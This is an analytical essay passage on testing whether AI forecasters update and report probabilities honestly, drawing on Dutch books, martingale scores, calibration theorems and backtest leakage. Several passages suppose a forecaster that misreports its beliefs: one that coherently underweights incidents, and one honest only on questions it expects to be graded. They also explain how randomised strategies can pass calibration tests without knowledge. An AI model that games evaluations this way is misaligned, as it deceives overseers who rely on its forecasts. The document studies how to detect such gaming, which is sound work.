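A Dutch book can punish a forecaster that plans to break this rule. Teller (1973), in *Conditionalization and observation*, published the argument and credited it entirely to David Lewis. Suppose the forecaster gives R a probability of 0.533 given D, but plans to stay at 0.40 if the developer announces deployment. The bettor sells it three tickets today, at prices that are fair by its own probabilities:

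| Ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if D and R | $0.32 |
| $0.533 if not D | $0.213 |
| $0.133 if D | $0.08 |

The forecaster pays 61.3 cents in total. If there is no deployment, it collects 53.3 cents and loses 8. If there is a deployment, it collects 13.3 cents and then sells the bettor a ticket on R at its new price of 40 cents. That ticket cancels out the first one, so the forecaster again ends up with 53.3 cents and loses 8.

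The bettor has to know in advance how the person plans to update their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Bas van Fraassen's point that if someone simply changes their mind tomorrow, the bettor couldn't have known today whether to sell these tickets or buy them. The argument counts against planning to update wrongly, but not against every unplanned change of mind. Gallow argues that the argument is invalid even for plans, because it works only if the things one might learn exclude each other.

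Van Fraassen's objection matters less for a language model with fixed weights, because an evaluator can find out in advance how the model plans to update. In one session, the evaluator asks for the probability of R given D. In another, the evaluator tells the model that D has happened, that is, that the developer has announced deployment, and asks for the probability of R. If the answers differ, the evaluator knows before any real announcement how the model's update would go wrong.

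Sometimes today's forecast should differ from the one the forecaster expects to give tomorrow. In an example by David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. He shouldn't believe it now. The rule that today's forecast should match the expected later one applies only to a forecaster that expects to reason well about whatever it learns. If our forecaster knows that a user's gut feeling will pull its answer up to 0.43 tomorrow, that gives it no reason to report 0.43 today.

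### Too much movement

An evaluator often doesn't know what the forecaster has learned, so can't work out how far its forecast should have moved. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test that needs only the forecasts. The test measures the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, and measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives.

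In our example, uncertainty about R starts at 0.24. News of deployment would raise it to 0.249, and news of no deployment would lower it to 0.16, so the expected fall is 0.0267. The expected movement is 0.60 × 0.133² + 0.40 × 0.20², which is also 0.0267.

A forecaster that keeps swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 moves a lot without becoming any surer. Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. If a rational forecaster starts at 0.50, its expected movement by the time the answer is known is 0.25, so there is at most a 5 percent chance that its movement exceeds 5, as it would after thirty-two swings. A tighter bound lowers that threshold to 2.69, which seventeen swings would exceed. Too little movement in a single series doesn't show that a forecaster is irrational, since a rational one may have received no news.

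In the 2019 working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin tested forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over three thousand people. On average, the forecasts moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. Prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair did much better, with movement almost equal to the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

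The test mainly detects forecasts that tend to drift back towards 0.5, and it misses some obvious faults. For example, a forecaster that always moves from 0.50 to 0.75 passes because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625, even though anyone could predict its next forecast.

### Do language models update well?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's changes of mind while reasoning are predictable. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates how strongly each step supports a given answer. The Martingale Score is the slope of a regression that predicts the next change in the rating from the current rating. It should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

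When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of six models, three prompts and three subjects. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView. At a score of 0.037, the gap between two forecasts that start 50 percentage points apart tends to grow by about 2 points with each step of reasoning. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average score.

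The models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so this study shows that their reasoning tends to strengthen their first impressions, but not how they respond to new evidence. The score also doesn't measure shifts that affect all beliefs equally, so a model that added 5 points to every forecast would score zero.

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) did give models new evidence, and found the opposite fault, over-reaction. Five models chose batches of simulated experiments, saw the results and chose again. They over-reacted most after the first batch. The two findings are compatible, since a model could cling to its first impression while thinking and still give it up too readily when results arrive. Part of the apparent over-reaction could also be models correcting starting beliefs that were too confident.

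Akke and colleagues also found that measurement errors can make a rational model appear to over-react. Suppose a model always believes R has probability 0.40, but the judge reads this as 0.35 or 0.45 at random. The next reading averages 0.40 in either case, so the average change is −0.05 after a reading of 0.45 and +0.05 after a reading of 0.35. This gives a slope of −1, which looks like extreme over-reaction even though the model's belief never changed. The models still over-reacted after the researchers corrected for these errors. Such errors push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

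A model's beliefs can drift even when it learns nothing. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their previous answers in view. Those answers came from the model itself, so they shouldn't have changed its average probability for each option. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Training the model to make its early predictions match its later ones greatly reduced the drift.

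The settled answers weren't a reliable guide to what the model knew. On one test of common sense, Llama's answers over a long run were right 50 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when the researchers asked it each question once. Starting the run with five answers that the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78 percent. Less drift also didn't always mean better calibration. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for good Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts.

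Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report the most encouraging results in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented protein classes and experiments, gave models the exact probability of each result for each class, and compared the models' beliefs with those required by Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the models updated badly even when the calculation was simple. With reasoning, modern models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but when it could, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as an ideal Bayesian.

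A modern model with the right tools can do the arithmetic of Bayesian updating, but Filbry and colleagues supplied the starting probabilities and the strength of the evidence. Nobody can tell a forecaster exactly how much more likely a near-miss in testing is if a serious incident is coming than if one isn't. A model that gets this wrong can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach a bad forecast.

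A dishonest forecaster can also update coherently. The forecaster that gives every incident half its proper weight reports 0.25 for R today, and plans to report 0.364 after news of deployment and 0.111 after news of no deployment. Weighted by its forecast of 0.55 for D, the two planned forecasts average 0.25, so Lewis's bettor can't exploit the plan. Across many similar cases, its average forecast would rise only from 0.25 to 0.263 after the announcements, but incidents would happen in 40 percent of the cases. An evaluator could catch it by comparing its forecasts with that rate.

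### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the right probability on each of many questions is 0.40, but the forecaster reports 0.25. Its expected Brier score is 0.2625 instead of 0.24, which is worse by 0.15² = 0.0225 per question. One outcome reveals almost nothing about a difference this small. If an incident happens, 0.25 scores 0.2025 worse than 0.40 would have, but if no incident happens, which is more likely, it scores 0.0975 better.

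The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.147, so its average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.147/√n. The expected gap of 0.0225 equals two standard errors at about 170 questions. With that many questions, the evaluator has only about a 50 percent chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors. An 80 percent chance requires about 345 questions.

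Testing calibration directly would take far fewer questions than comparing Brier scores. If incidents happen in 40 percent of the cases where the forecaster reported 25 percent, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 43 questions. Comparing Brier scores takes about four times as many because it tests whether 0.25 or 0.40 is closer to the actual frequency. The midpoint between them, 0.325, is half as far from the true rate of 0.40 as 0.25 is, and halving the distance quadruples the number of questions needed. But evaluators rarely have even 43 questions with the same forecast, and most developers won't release 43 comparable systems in a decade.

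All of these numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.01, an unlimited number of questions provides no more evidence than 100 independent ones, so the evaluator can never reach 170. AI incidents could easily be more correlated than that, because one new attack or one lax regulator could affect many systems in the same year.

When the answers to questions are correlated, a forecaster can also top the ranking by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about American politics that depend on who wins the next presidential election. Suppose each party has an even chance, and the winner decides every answer. An honest forecaster reports 50 percent on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that picks a winner and treats that result as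 certain gets either 0 or 1. Its expected score is worse, at 0.5, but half the time it beats every honest competitor, and its forecasts are perfectly coherent. An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a procedure that produces calibrated forecasts without any knowledge of the weather. It works by choosing forecasts partly at random. If a forecaster used a fixed rule, it could in principle rain exactly when the forecast was below 50 percent, which would make the forecasts badly calibrated. The weather can't depend on the forecast in this way if it is determined before the forecaster makes the random choice.

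Sergiu Hart used the minimax theorem to give a short explanation of why such a method exists. He treated forecasting as a game between a forecaster who tries to be calibrated and an opponent who chooses the outcomes to prevent it. If the forecaster knew the probabilities the opponent was using, they could report those probabilities, rounded slightly, and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster must therefore have a single random strategy that works almost as well against anything the opponent does.

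In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument from calibration to every test that ends after a fixed number of periods and is very likely to pass a forecaster that knows the true probabilities. For any such test, a forecaster that doesn't know those probabilities can use a randomized strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever happens.

In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni considered a more demanding setup, in which the forecaster starts by submitting a complete theory that gives a forecast for every possible course of events. An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the decision to reject a theory at any date uses only the forecasts up to that date. There are tests it can't pass, but they must use forecasts that are conditional on events that haven't happened yet, which gives evaluators another reason to ask conditional questions.

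These theorems don't mean that calibrated language models know nothing, and a model would follow these strategies only if it were trying to beat the test. But a forecaster can be calibrated and uninformative without trying to beat the test, like the one that gave rain a 50 percent chance every day.

### Tests that are harder to fool

A proper score such as the Brier score has no pass mark for an ignorant forecaster to aim at, so an evaluator can interpret it only by comparing it with another forecaster's score, or at least with the score from forecasting the base rate. For example, a Brier score of 0.25 is terrible for predicting sunrises but the best anyone can expect for predicting fair coin flips.

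Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that comparing rival forecasters avoids the earlier impossibility result. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that forecaster in a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. The test compares how much probability each gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.40 probability of an incident on every question and another gives 0.25. Each incident multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and each non-incident multiplies them by 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If 0.40 is right, the odds grow twentyfold after about 55 questions on average. If neither forecaster knows the truth, the test can only pick the one that is less wrong. Two models with the same blind spot would both do badly, and comparing them would not reveal it.

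An ignorant forecaster might also be unable to compute the strategy it needs. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can reliably fool only by solving very hard computational problems. Sandroni's strategies can therefore be too hard to compute in practice. But Fortnow and Vohra designed their test specially, so an evaluator can't assume that ordinary forecasting tests are as hard to fool.

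Glenn Shafer's 2021 paper *Testing by Betting* describes how to test a forecaster by betting on real outcomes. The bettor starts with $1, bets at the forecaster's stated probabilities and never risks more than they have. If those probabilities are right, the bettor's expected wealth stays at $1, so their chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

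A bettor who believes the probability is 0.40 should spend a fifth of its money on tickets each time it bets against the forecaster that reports 0.25. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1.6 after an incident and by 0.8 otherwise, the same factors that multiply the odds in the comparison of rivals. Over 100 questions, the bettor turns $1 into about $224 if 40 incidents happen, but into less than a cent if only 25 do.

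Unlike a Dutch book, this strategy can lose money, and it works only if the bettor knows something the forecaster doesn't know or isn't reporting. A bettor who fails to get rich may just have had a bad strategy. But the questions don't need to be independent, as long as they resolve one at a time and the forecaster can revise its later forecasts after seeing the earlier outcomes. The evaluator also doesn't need to fix the number of questions in advance, and can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

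### Questions without usable outcomes

All of these methods need outcomes, and many important questions won't resolve in time. Others never resolve because of how people act on the forecast. If the developer cancels any release for which P(R given D) is above 0.50, the honest forecast of 0.533 leads to a cancellation and nobody learns whether it was right, while the distorted forecast of 0.364 leads to a release and eventually an outcome. The evaluator therefore collects outcomes only for forecasts of 0.50 or below.

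Evaluators can avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. But the answers may have leaked into its training data or search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that the choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and we put the question to a model in 2025. If the model knows the question has already resolved, it can work out the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The researchers found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and 10 percent in another had a similar flaw.

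The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the answers couldn't have been memorized. Four models still did significantly better on the older questions and so looked contaminated. This can happen without leakage because a model's training data is legitimately more informative about events soon after the cutoff than about those much later. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions the evaluator asks.

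Even a little leakage can make a forecaster look much more accurate. If it would have given 0.40 to an event that happened, but a half-remembered news story moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.70, its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. That is three quarters of the reduction it would get from knowing the answer.

Zhang and Stadie address this problem by using outside information. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden drop in performance exactly at a known cutoff suggests leakage. The evaluator can also compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. With these methods, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore still be useful if the evaluator has this kind of outside information.

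Neither backtests nor live tests can rule out that a forecaster is honest only on questions that will be graded. Such a forecaster could report its true beliefs on thousands of questions about this year and lie about 2036, and its Brier score would still be excellent. Keeping secret which questions will count deters lying only in proportion to how likely the forecaster thinks grading is. If it thinks a question has a 10 percent chance of counting, the expected Brier penalty for reporting 0.25 when it believes 0.40 falls from 0.0225 to 0.00225. It can also tell from the date that a question about 2036 won't be graded soon.

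Coherence can let graded questions slightly constrain the answers to ungraded ones, as anchor questions do. Suppose the forecaster believes a serious incident has a 0.40 probability this year and a 0.90 probability within ten years. It reports the one-year figure honestly because the evaluator will soon be able to check it. An incident this year is also an incident within ten years, so the forecaster can't coherently report less than 0.40 for the ten-year question, but it can still report 0.45 rather than 0.90.
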